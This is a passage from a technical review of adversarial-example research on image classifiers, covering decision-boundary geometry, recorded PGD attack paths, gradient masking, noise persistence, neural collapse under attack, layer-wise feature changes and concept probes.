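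### Why boundaries lie close to images

Researchers have proposed several descriptions of the boundary to explain why such small perturbations work. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) calls the question an open problem. The descriptions differ in where they place the misclassified inputs.

| Picture | Where misclassified inputs lie | What measurements should find |
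|---|---|---|
| Isolated pockets | In small, scattered regions | Mixtures of successful perturbations often fail |
| Large connected regions | In broad regions just past the boundary | Many perpendicular directions and their mixtures succeed |
| Tilted boundary | Past a boundary at a shallow angle to the data | Short perturbations follow directions in which the data barely vary |
| Dimpled boundary | Just off the surface that contains the images | Short perturbations leave that surface, and the boundary bends around the images |

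Paiton and colleagues' mixtures are the most direct evidence against isolated pockets, an idea they associate with Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 study. Most mixtures that stayed in the valid range met the boundary at a similar distance, as expected if the region beyond it were connected. But the binary search finds only one crossing per direction, so it could miss small islands closer to the image or gaps farther out. Classifying many points along each direction would be a stronger test.

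The tilted boundary comes from Tanay and Griffin. According to *Adaptive Attack Detection in Text Classification* (2023), they argued in 2016 that adversarial examples occur where the boundary runs close to a sub-manifold of the data, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Suppose two classes sit at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so the data vary only along the first axis. The boundary $x_1 = 0$ separates them with a margin of 1. The tilted boundary $x_1 + 10x_2 = 0$ also separates them, but its margin is only 0.1, and the shortest perturbation across it points 84 degrees away from the line that contains the data.

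Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extend this idea to curved boundaries. They propose that training first pulls the boundary close to the surface that contains the images, then bends it into shallow dimples so that it passes on the correct side of each training example. They observed both phases in small networks with two or three inputs. For a CIFAR-10 network, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This result is less striking because the distance was already small before training.

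To test the model on photographs, Shamir and colleagues approximated the image surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Small changes to the code give directions along the surface. They ran $\ell_2$ PGD with the margin loss, stopping at the first change of label, and projected each gradient either onto the surface or away from it. Perturbations along the surface had to be about four to six times as long as unrestricted ones to change the label, while those away from it had to be almost no longer.

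The surface has few dimensions, and restricting an attack to any small subspace would make it harder. This result therefore may not show that the boundary is close only in directions that leave the surface. For a linear classifier, restricting the attack to a random $k$-dimensional subspace of the $n$-dimensional input space lengthens the shortest perturbation by a factor of about $\sqrt{n/k}$. The table compares this prediction with the measured distances, all relative to the unrestricted attack.

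| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of surface / input | 16 / 784 | 128 / 3,072 | 3,584 / 150,528 |
| Along the surface: measured | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Along a random subspace of equal size: predicted | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Away from the surface: measured | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Away from a random subspace: predicted | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Most of the difference between the two attacks therefore comes from the number of dimensions. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was closer along the surface than along a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. It was farther only on CIFAR-10, where the attack along the surface took steps of length 1.2 and stopped after an average distance of 1.87, so it could easily have overshot the boundary. Shamir and colleagues also report how perpendicular unrestricted perturbations were to the surface. These perturbations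 were more perpendicular than random vectors only on CIFAR-10.

The estimated surface may also be too inaccurate for this test. The reconstructed CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, while the unrestricted attack only needed to move images about 0.3. The directions of the surface at the reconstruction could therefore differ from those at the original image.

Under the dimpled model, Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples, which would make the boundary turn more sharply. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattened the boundary, both near adversarial examples and between test images. Their measurements count against Shamir and colleagues' prediction, but they don't cover the whole boundary, so the sharper turns could be elsewhere.

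Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' results on filtered images are harder to reconcile with either the tilted or the dimpled picture. The training images contained no high frequencies, so the network's boundary could have been anywhere along high-frequency directions without causing a training error. Both pictures suggest that margins in those directions would be small, but the measured margins were large.

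The result may depend on which directions lack variation in the training data. When Bai and colleagues surrounded the original pixels with pixels that stayed constant throughout training, as described in the previous section, PGD relied almost entirely on the constant pixels. A convolutional network applies the same filter weights across the image, so it often can't ignore a pixel position without also ignoring positions that carry information, but it can ignore high frequencies by learning smoother filters. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) treats a direction as off the manifold if the data vary little along it, whether or not it is useful for classification. That definition would put both the constant pixels and the missing frequencies off the manifold, yet the boundary was close along the constant pixels and far away along the missing frequencies.

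## What recorded attack paths show

Most boundary measurements use only the end points of attacks. The steps in between show how fast the loss rose, whether the attack kept changing direction and when the label changed. PGD computes most of this anyway, so recording it takes almost no extra computation. It is hard, though, to separate the network's effect on these records from the effect of the attack's settings.

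### Measuring a path

Researchers usually take three measurements:

1. The loss at each step, $L^t = L(x + \delta^t, y)$.
2. The cosine similarity of successive gradients, $\dfrac{g^t \cdot g^{t+1}}{\lVert g^t\rVert\,\lVert g^{t+1}\rVert}$. It is 1 if the direction stays the same, 0 if it turns by 90 degrees and negative if it turns back.
3. The first-failure step, which is the smallest $t$ at which the network mislabels $x + \delta^t$.

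A misclassified input has a cross-entropy loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because the true class's probability can't be above one half.

Gradient similarity needs more careful interpretation, partly because some researchers compare the signs of the gradients instead of the gradients. If a fraction $f$ of the signs change between two steps, their similarity is $1 - 2f$. Doldo and colleagues recorded this value on a robust CIFAR-10 network, where it settled at about 0.7 once the attack cycled between two points. So about 15% of the pixel values were switching direction at every step, and the other 85% must have been stuck at the edge of their allowed range. A high similarity can therefore occur even when an attack is making no progress.

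The step size affects all three measurements. With $\ell_\infty$ steps of $\varepsilon/4$ from the original image, each pixel's change can take only nine values between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so a path can return to exactly the same point. An $\ell_2$ path isn't confined to such a grid and would rarely repeat a point exactly. In all twelve robust networks that Doldo and colleagues tested, the median first-failure step was two or three among images on which the attack eventually succeeded. Most of the variation between those images is therefore recorded in only a few whole numbers, and halving the step size would roughly double those numbers even if the network stayed the same.

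Attacks designed for strength may give even less detail. Xie and colleagues start with a step of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the box, and then shrink the steps to zero. This helps the search explore, but a single early step can cross the whole box, leaving no recorded points in between.

A random start also moves the beginning of the path away from the original image. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, a random point in the $\ell_\infty$ box is typically $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%, as far from the original in Euclidean distance as a corner is. The early steps therefore show the region around a noisy image, and the path may never pass through the original.

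### Comparing paths with robust accuracy

Durgule tested whether these measurements indicate how robust a network is. The study used three versions of a small Fashion-MNIST network with two convolutional layers and one linear layer. One had standard training, and two had adversarial training with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The adversarial training gave equal weight to the loss on original and perturbed images. The table shows each version's accuracy under the worst of three 20-step attacks on each image.

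| Training | Unperturbed images | PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Each recorded path came from a single random start on an image that the model classified correctly, with a step size of a quarter of the budget. Durgule recorded paths at both budgets but presents only those at 0.1.

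The standard model's loss rose quickly. The two robust models' losses rose slowly and ended at similar averages, 0.388 and 0.440, and the areas under their loss curves differed by about 14%. Their gradient similarity differed much more. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, with standard deviations of 0.208 and 0.300 across images. Similarity in the model trained at 0.2 then rose during the attack.

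Durgule concludes that the geometry of a path doesn't measure robustness on its own. The main evidence is that the two robust models had similar loss curves, although their robust accuracies at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ were almost 60 percentage points apart.

But the loss curves come from attacks at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where the models' robust accuracies differed by only 2.3 points. Of the images each model classified correctly before the attack, one model still classified about 85% correctly afterward and the other about 89%. One would expect similar losses from models with such similar accuracies.

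The losses at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ would almost certainly be different. At that budget, the model trained at 0.1 misclassified about 90% of its initially correct images, and each misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so its average final loss must be at least about 0.6 even if every other image has zero loss. The model trained at 0.2 misclassified only 19% of its initially correct images, so its loss would probably rise much less.

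The conclusion is better supported for gradient similarity, which differed greatly between two models with nearly the same robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and so doesn't measure robustness at that budget. It might still predict how a model will do at larger budgets, but two robust models are too few to tell. Durgule suggests that training at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ flattened the loss around each image, so the attack's direction varied for a few steps before becoming consistent.

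According to Durgule, the first-failure step separated the models most clearly. The standard model usually failed after one step, the failures of the model trained at 0.1 were scattered along the path, and many images survived the whole attack on the model trained at 0.2. This measurement partly repeats the success rate, because the share of images that never fail is the robust accuracy for that set of starts. The contrast between the two robust models is also hard to reconcile with the table, since at least 85% of the images should have survived in both, leaving few failures to scatter. A count of failures at each step would resolve the discrepancy.

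A matched comparison would measure paths and accuracy at the same budget, from the same starting points, and on images that every model classifies correctly. It would include models whose robust accuracies differ at that budget, with several training runs of each, because differences between images don't measure differences between networks. Researchers could then test whether paths predict which of several networks with equal robust accuracy at a small budget will be more accurate under attack at a larger one. If so, the paths would contain information that the success rate at the small budget doesn't.

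### Counting steps as a measure of distance

Some researchers have used the first-failure step as a stand-in for the distance to the boundary. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) estimates this distance as $\kappa\alpha$, where $\kappa$ is the number of steps PGD needs to fool the network and $\alpha$ is the step size. Its training method, GAIRAT, gives more weight to images on which the network fails early, on the grounds that they are closest to the boundary.

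If the attack starts at the original image and succeeds, $\kappa\alpha$ is an upper bound on the $\ell_\infty$ margin, because no pixel can move by more than $\alpha$ per step. The bound may be loose, since pixels can move back and forth. If the attack fails, $\kappa$ is the maximum number of steps, and $\kappa\alpha$ gives no bound on the margin.

*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a failed attack can be misleading. On one image, PGD's loss almost stopped rising at step 14, and the attack still hadn't succeeded after 50 steps. A version of PGD with momentum and a search for the best step size followed a very similar path but fooled the network at step 15. Judged by the number of steps needed to fool the network, the image looked as safe as possible under the first attack and fairly vulnerable under the second.

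Wang and colleagues replace the step count with the true class's probability minus the highest probability among the wrong classes. This difference is continuous, and computing it on the original image requires no attack. But it isn't a distance to the boundary either, because multiplying all the logits by a constant changes it without moving the boundary.

### When a path stalls

A path can stop making progress either because no boundary lies within the budget or because the gradient no longer points towards one. The second case is called gradient masking, and it is often indistinguishable from real robustness on the loss curve alone.

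*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests PGD on networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Three convolutional networks with ordinary training still classified some images correctly when the attack could change the pixels without limit. This accuracy can't be real robustness, since an unlimited attack could turn an empty bubble into a filled one. Numerical instability had made the computed gradients zero, so PGD had no direction to follow.

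Because the task has only two classes, the choice between cross-entropy and the margin loss matters here only through rounding. Mahmood and colleagues restored the attack by adapting the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that divides the gap between two logits by another difference of logits:

$$\frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Rescaling the logits doesn't change this ratio, so very large logits don't flatten it. The original needs at least three classes, which is why they had to modify it.

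Masking can also be partial. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with GAIRAT. Its accuracy under ordinary 20-step PGD was 53.76%, while a network with ordinary adversarial training reached 46.73%. When they multiplied the logits by 10 during the attack, the GAIRAT network's accuracy fell to 43.89% and the other network's rose to 52.61%. Comparing each network's lowest accuracy puts GAIRAT about three points behind instead of seven points ahead.

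Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop in GAIRAT's accuracy under scaled-up logits to stronger gradients. The gradient's direction probably matters more. An $\ell_\infty$ step is the same size whatever the gradient's length, unless the gradient is zero, and larger logits turn the gradient, which is a mixture of boundary normals, towards the normal for the leading wrong class. Running 200 small steps without the scaling barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so a loss curve that has levelled off isn't evidence that the search is complete.

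A plot of the loss around an image can also fail to reveal gradient masking. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on random filters, plots the loss along two random directions within 3/255 of an image. The surface is smooth and almost flat, varying by only about 0.00005, which the paper takes as a sign that the defence doesn't mask gradients. Smoothness is evidence against a jagged loss that would send the attack in arbitrary directions, but a saturated loss is also smooth and flat. Two random directions among thousands are also likely to miss the steep one. A plot along the attack's own direction would be more useful.

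### Checking the optimiser

Several checks help to show whether a failed path reflects the boundary or the optimiser.

Random restarts help when the attack is stuck at a local peak. They don't help if the gradient is zero everywhere, and they often change little even when the gradients are good. Doldo and colleagues restarted PGD from a new random point whenever it began to cycle, which lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points on seven CIFAR networks.

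Changing the loss or the scale of the logits can reveal masking that restarts do not reveal, as in the ballot and GAIRAT networks. Neither scale in the GAIRAT experiment was best for both networks, so one has to try several scales and keep the worst result for each image.

A much larger perturbation budget should let the attack make the network misclassify every image. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty. Passing this check is weak evidence that the attack works well, because an attack may succeed at a huge budget and still miss nearby boundary points at a small one.

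Attacks that don't use gradients, such as SPSA and Square Attack, avoid the problem. They are usually less efficient than PGD when its gradients are informative, so if they succeed where PGD failed, the gradients may have been uninformative.

*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), an audit of quantum attention networks, combines several of these checks. PGD must fool the network when given 20 times the usual budget, SPSA must not reach a higher loss than PGD, PGD must beat a random perturbation, and the loss must never fall as the budget grows. All 50 tests, each on a single example, passed. But the last check could hardly fail, because the audit carries the best perturbation from each smaller budget over to the larger ones. When it ran PGD separately at each budget, the loss rose consistently in only 35 of 40 distinct evaluations. In the other five, PGD found a weaker attack at a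 larger budget than at a smaller one, so it had missed a stronger perturbation that the larger budget allowed.

AutoAttack, the usual standard for these checks, runs four attacks: two versions of Auto-PGD, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and Square Attack. Xie and colleagues note that it is slow, sometimes taking longer than training the network. For most of the robust ImageNet networks that Doldo and colleagues tested, fixed-step PGD came within one percentage point of AutoAttack's benchmark scores. The gap was up to three points on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD alone was weaker than fixed-step PGD on five of the seven CIFAR networks they compared, leaving robust accuracy up to 11 points higher.

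In a study of paths, AutoAttack is probably best run on the same images to mark those where it succeeds and the recorded attack fails. The recorded paths for those images show where the optimiser got stuck, and including them would make the boundary seem farther away than it is.

Another option is to record an attack that moves along the decision boundary. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) describes one that searches the linear regions of a network. At almost every iteration, two classes have tied scores on the current image, so the path gives a new boundary point, whereas a PGD path may cross the boundary only once.

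### Noise on either side of the boundary

A path gives the network's label only at the points it visits. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) also sampled around points on the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version. At each point they added Gaussian noise and used bisection to estimate the largest standard deviation $\sigma$ up to which at least 70% of the noisy copies kept the point's label. They call this value the point's 0.7-persistence.

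For a flat boundary between two classes, one can calculate the persistence exactly. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, so at a distance $d$ the share of copies that keep their label is $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this to 0.7 gives

$$\sigma = \frac{d}{\Phi^{-1}(0.7)} \approx 1.9\,d.$$

If the boundary is flat, an image at a distance of 1 from it has ten times the persistence of an adversarial example that is 0.1 past it. Low persistence in adversarial examples may therefore mean only that the attack stopped soon after crossing the boundary.

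Bell and colleagues found low persistence in most cases. For photographs of goldfinches, persistence in the VGG16 network averaged 0.0145 for the original images and 0.0012 for those that PGD had altered. For AlexNet, the averages were 0.0162 and 0.0050. They also compared networks of different complexity on MNIST, using an attack that searches for small perturbations.

| MNIST network | Perturbation size per pixel | Persistence, original | Persistence, adversarial |
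|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, strongest regularisation | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 32 channels | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.08 |

In the simplest network, adversarial images were more stable than the originals. The attack had to change these images much more, which may have moved them deeper into the wrong class. Noise with a standard deviation of 12 would completely hide a digit whose pixels run from 0 to 1, so the figure of 12 may mostly reflect which class the network assigns to pure noise.

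Measuring persistence along the line helps with the problem of distance. If the boundary is flat, persistence should fall to zero at the crossing and rise again at the same rate on the other side, whatever the angle of the line. In Bell and colleagues' ImageNet example, which leads from a goldfinch to an indigo bunting, persistence dropped around the boundary. They conclude that the boundary bends in favour of the original class. But persistence would also drop at a flat boundary, so the evidence for bending has to come from persistence staying low beyond it. Comparing points at equal distances on either side of the boundary, for many images, would make the case much stronger.

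Slight bending could have a large effect in high dimensions. Noise changes the average gap between two logits by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where $H$ is the gap's matrix of second derivatives. The trace sums the bending in every direction, so thousands of small contributions can add up to more than the gap itself. This fits the higher mean curvature that Paiton and colleagues found between images and their adversarial examples.

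The choice of a 70% threshold can also affect the results. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) found that other thresholds made little difference for the indigo bunting image but changed the results more for a goldfinch image that PGD had altered to be classified as an alligator lizard.

An image can be stable under noise but vulnerable to PGD, or the reverse, because PGD searches for the easiest route to one class while noise samples all directions. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) reports that real images need very few PGD steps to reach the boundary with a randomly chosen class, and that adversarial images can need more.

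### The angle of crossing

Bell and colleagues also measured the angle at which a straight line between two images meets the boundary. They proceeded as follows.

1. Find the crossing point on the line by bisection.
2. Draw 5,000 points around it, with a standard deviation of $10^{-6}$.
3. Attack each point until it changes sides, then use bisection to find where it crossed.
4. Find the direction in which these 5,000 crossings vary least, and take it as the boundary normal.

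Lines between two test images and lines from test images to adversarial images both tended to cross the decision boundary at a slant, but the lines to adversarial images were closer to perpendicular. Some of this difference is expected, because the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, and a random line in MNIST's 784 dimensions would typically be within about two degrees of parallel to the boundary.

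The loss gradients weren't perpendicular to the boundary either. Bell and colleagues point out that this can happen with more than two classes, because the loss also depends on classes that aren't tied. The gradient of the difference between the two tied logits is exactly perpendicular wherever the boundary is smooth. Computing it at the crossing point would take one backward pass and would directly check the estimate from 5,000 attacks.

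In the dissertation, Bell conjectures that slanted crossings indicate sharp corners in the boundary, and that these corners lead to adversarial examples. But a line can also cross a flat boundary at any angle, so the angle alone can't reveal a corner. To find one, researchers would have to check for abrupt changes between the normals at neighbouring crossing points.

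## What happens to features inside the network

Recording a network's activations layer by layer shows where a barely visible perturbation turns into a change of label. The last feature layer is the easiest place to start, because many trained classifiers arrange their features there in nearly the same pattern, and distances in that pattern are simple to calculate.

### Neural collapse

Training often continues after a network classifies every training image correctly, since the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho described what happens to the features in this phase in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They called it neural collapse. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, reviews its four parts:

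1. The features of all training images in a class gather at one point, the class mean $\mu_c$.
2. Measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths and are equally far apart. They form a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four.
3. The class weight vectors $w_c$ point in the same directions as the class means.
4. The network predicts whichever class has the nearest mean.

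The angles follow from symmetry. Take $K$ class means of length 1, measured from their centre, so that they sum to zero. The dot product of one mean with this sum is $1 + (K-1)\cos\theta = 0$, so $\cos\theta = -1/(K-1)$. For ten classes the cosine is $-1/9$ and the angle is 96.38 degrees. The distance between two means is

$$\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert = \sqrt{2 + \tfrac{2}{9}} \approx 1.49.$$

If the classes also have equal biases, the boundary between two of them consists of the points equally far from both means. It crosses the line between the means at the midpoint, about 0.745 from each. An attack that started from one mean and stopped at the boundary would therefore move the features half as far as one that reached the other mean.

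| Position on the line between two means | Distance travelled | Angle to target mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original class mean | 0 | 96.4° |
| Decision boundary | 0.745 | 48.2° |
| 83% of the way | 1.24 | 11.4° |
| Target class mean | 1.49 | 0° |

Features in real networks typically only approximate neural collapse, for example because the deep layers can't rearrange earlier features arbitrarily (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2022, *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*). Features of test images are also more spread out than those of the training images, which neural collapse describes.

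### Where attacked images end up

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested whether neural collapse survives PGD. They trained two convolutional networks, a VGG11 and a ResNet-18, for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On the CIFAR images, their main attack took ten $\ell_\infty$ steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. They made most of their measurements on training images, where the collapse is clearest.

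In standard networks, attacked images of the same true class no longer gathered at one point, and the class means no longer formed a simplex. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 had almost no effect, so the size of the perturbation can't explain the result.

Much of the pattern returned when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by predicted class instead. The mean of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the original mean of that class. They describe the angles between these means as small, comparing 0.2 radians (11.4 degrees) with the 96.38 degrees between classes. They call this "cluster leaping" because the features seem to jump from one class's cluster to another's.

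This result is for untargeted attacks, and averaging could produce it even if no image reached the mean of its new class. Suppose the images that end up in class $t$ come equally from the other nine classes, and each stops at the boundary, halfway between its own class mean and $\mu_t$. The nine original means add up to $-\mu_t$, so the group's average is $\tfrac{4}{9}\mu_t$. This average points exactly at $\mu_t$, although every image is 48 degrees away from it. The average would be less than half as long as $\mu_t$, so its length is as important as its angle.

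The targeted attacks are better evidence. Su and colleagues perturbed images from each class towards the next class in a circular order, so every target received images from only one class. If the features of those images had stopped at the boundary, their average would have been 48 degrees from the target mean. The attack succeeded on every image, and the averages again pointed close to the target means and were separated by nearly equal angles. So the attack carried features well past the boundary. But their lengths varied, and the features in each group were more scattered than those of unperturbed images.

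The direction of a targeted attack given earlier, $\sum_k p_k(w_t - w_k)$, explains both the direction and the lengths of these averages. At the target mean, the other nine classes are tied, and because the weight vectors sum to zero, this expression is a multiple of $w_t$. From there the attack pushes the features straight outwards, which makes them longer but doesn't turn them. Nothing in the loss makes them stop at the mean. (This ignores the Jacobian, which also affects where the features can go.)

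### Early layers keep more of the original class

Su and colleagues also built a classifier from each layer's activations. It computes the mean activation vector of each class on unperturbed training images, then assigns a new image to the class with the nearest mean. In the early layers of standard CIFAR-10 networks, this classifier labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, on both training and test data. The full networks labelled none of the attacked training images correctly. The nearest-mean classifier's accuracy fell quickly in later layers, and in the last layer it was almost always wrong.

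The 40% isn't a robust accuracy in the usual sense, because the PGD attack targeted the full network, not the early-layer classifier. An attack on that classifier would probably lower its accuracy much further. The early layers also separate the classes poorly even without an attack. Su and colleagues found that original and attacked images were about equally clustered in those layers, so 40% may be close to the classifier's accuracy on original images.

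Early layers keep more of the original class mainly because the perturbation starts small and grows. For example, suppose an attack changes the input by 2% of the typical difference between two images, and each of ten layers increases the change, relative to the typical difference at that layer, by half. After the tenth layer, the relative change is 58 times larger and exceeds the typical difference. Random noise doesn't grow this way because most of it lies in directions that the later layers barely respond to. PGD's gradient passes through all the layers, so the attack finds directions that they amplify together.

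In *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, Steinberg and Munro (2022) measured this growth at ten points in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They divided the distance between each image's original and attacked activations by the average distance between two different images at the same point. They tested the one-step fast gradient sign method, Kurakin and colleagues' iterated version of it (PGD without a random start), and Carlini and Wagner's attack. For all three, the relative change mostly grew with depth, except for a drop between the 512 features of the last layer and the ten logits.

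Carlini and Wagner's attack moved the features least, which makes sense because it stops near the boundary. Its largest late jump came at the last step, between the class probabilities and the predicted label. Two classes are nearly tied at the boundary, so a tiny change in their probabilities is enough to switch the label.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, found the same growth in five ImageNet networks, using 42,000 images attacked towards chosen classes. The cosine similarity between an image's original and attacked activations fell faster and faster with depth. Under PGD, it was close to 0.2 in the final layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNet. They didn't compare this with the similarity between ordinary images of the two classes, so it is unclear whether the features reached the target class or went somewhere else.

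The growth may be concentrated in a few layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each layer multiplied the squared change, adjusted for the number of activations. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, at least one layer's multiplication exceeded the range set by harmless image changes in 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. The largest multiplication accounted for 70% of the total on average.

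That 70% makes the growth seem more concentrated than it is, because Yun and colleagues add factors that multiply. If nine layers each double the change and a tenth multiplies it by 42, the tenth accounts for 70% of the sum, but the other nine together multiply the change by 512. The comparison with harmless changes is the stronger result because it adjusts for layers that amplify every kind of change, which the 70% figure does not.

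### Where the vulnerability begins

*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that adversarially retraining only the early layers made networks much less vulnerable, while retraining only the late layers failed to make them robust. The late layers are therefore not necessarily the cause of the vulnerability. The distributions of original and attacked activations also differed substantially at every level. The paper concludes that attacks produce new kinds of feature vectors in the early layers, rather than simply turning the representation of one image into that of another.

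This seems to contradict Su and colleagues, who describe original and attacked images as indistinguishable to the early layers. But they compared how tightly the classes clustered and which class mean was nearest. An attack could push activations in an unusual direction, perpendicular to the differences between class means, without affecting either measure. Later layers could then amplify that change enough to alter the label. Retraining the early layers would remove the unusual activations before they grew, while retraining only the late layers would leave them in place.

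*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) gives some support to this. For each layer, it looks up the 75 training images whose activations are closest to those of the attacked image. Over successive layers, these neighbours shift gradually from the correct class to the wrong one. Even in the lower layers, they come from more classes than an ordinary image's neighbours do. The early representation is therefore already ambiguous, though it hasn't moved to the wrong class.

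### The effect of the attack's norm

Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024), in *Not So Robust after All*, compared how $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks affect features in three ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used a form of canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of features that correlate most strongly between the original and attacked images. A value of 1 means the original features predict the attacked ones perfectly.

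| Attack | Standard model | Robust model ($\ell_2$) | Robust model ($\ell_\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_2$, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | 0.686 | 0.981 | 0.989 |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$, $\varepsilon = 0.025$ | 0.587 | 0.751 | 0.822 |
| One step, $\ell_2$, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | 0.833 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| One step, $\ell_\infty$, $\varepsilon = 0.025$ | 0.618 | 0.780 | 0.837 |

Garaev and colleagues conclude that $\ell_\infty$ attacks disturb the features more than $\ell_2$ attacks and are harder to resist. But the Euclidean length of their $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can be more than five times the $\ell_2$ budget. They point out this mismatch, and it could explain the whole difference in results between the two norms.

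Comparisons within one norm are fairer. With the same $\ell_2$ budget, PGD lowered the standard model's correlation to 0.686, compared with 0.833 for a single step. The robust models' features changed much less than the standard model's under every attack in the table.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training changes where a network places attacked images in feature space. In Su and colleagues' robust networks, the features of original and attacked training images both collapsed toward their class means, and the two sets of means formed the same simplex. The features of attacked images were more spread out around the means. Assigning each training image to the nearest class mean was therefore also a robust classifier.

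These networks classified every training image correctly with and without the perturbation, so the attacks could no longer move the images' features across a decision boundary. On test images, robust accuracy was below 40% and the attacked features didn't form a simplex. The collapse of attacked training images may therefore mostly reflect how well the network has fitted them, rather than how it would respond to an attack on a new image.

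Robust networks also differed from standard ones in their early layers. Clustering increased more slowly with depth, and the early-layer classifiers did worse on attacked images. Su and colleagues warn against comparing these accuracies directly, because each network faced perturbations made for it, and those that fool a robust network may have to change the early layers more.

The pattern was different with TRADES, a training method that minimises

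$$L(x, y) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second penalises any difference between the class probabilities before and after the attack, and PGD chooses $\delta$ to make that difference large. Su and colleagues set $\beta$ to 6. Both terms fell to nearly zero on the training data, but the features didn't collapse. The measures of remaining variation were about ten times as large as with adversarial training, and the class means didn't approach a simplex.

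So neural collapse isn't necessary for robustness, and the standard networks show that it isn't sufficient either. The distances of 1.49 and 0.745 therefore can't be assumed for every robust model. To judge how far an attack has moved a TRADES network's features, one first has to locate the network's class means and boundaries.

### Which concepts change

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a named property, such as "yellow" or "round", from one layer's activations. Training leaves the network's weights fixed and fits a direction $v$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(v \cdot h + b)$ estimates the probability that the property is present, where $h$ is the layer's activation vector and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Running the probe at each step of an attack shows whether the property appears or disappears, which distances between activations don't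 reveal.

Preliminary experiments probed CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, during PGD attacks on photographs of fruit and vegetables. When the attack made CLIP classify a lemon as a tomato, the "ovaloid" probe in layer 11 faded and the "sphere" probe switched on, though the "sphere" probe hardly changed in layers 0 and 6. When the attack changed the classification from lemon to banana, the "yellow" probe stayed on, as expected if the attack changes only the features that distinguish the two fruits.

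But a probe may detect something other than the concept it is named after. In photographs of fruit, "sphere" correlates with being a tomato or an orange, so the "sphere" probe could partly be detecting the class. It would then activate whenever the network's label changed to tomato, even if nothing about roundness had changed. The probe was also less accurate in early layers, which weakens the evidence that the concept stayed the same there. Training it without any images of the target class would be a better test.

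Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, studied individual channels of a ResNet-152. They named each channel after the concept whose labelled image regions best matched the places where the channel was most active. In an attack that changed the prediction from table lamp to studio couch, "lamp" channels in the last stage became less active and "sofa" channels more active. In another, from airliner to seashore, "airplane" channels became less active and "beach" channels more active. Channels in shallow layers mostly matched colours and textures.

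These examples show that attacks can activate channels associated with the target, but the channel names are only approximate. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between its active regions and the concept's regions was above 4% of their combined area. Channels near the output also feed almost directly into the class scores, so an attack that raises the "studio couch" score is likely to activate a "sofa" channel.

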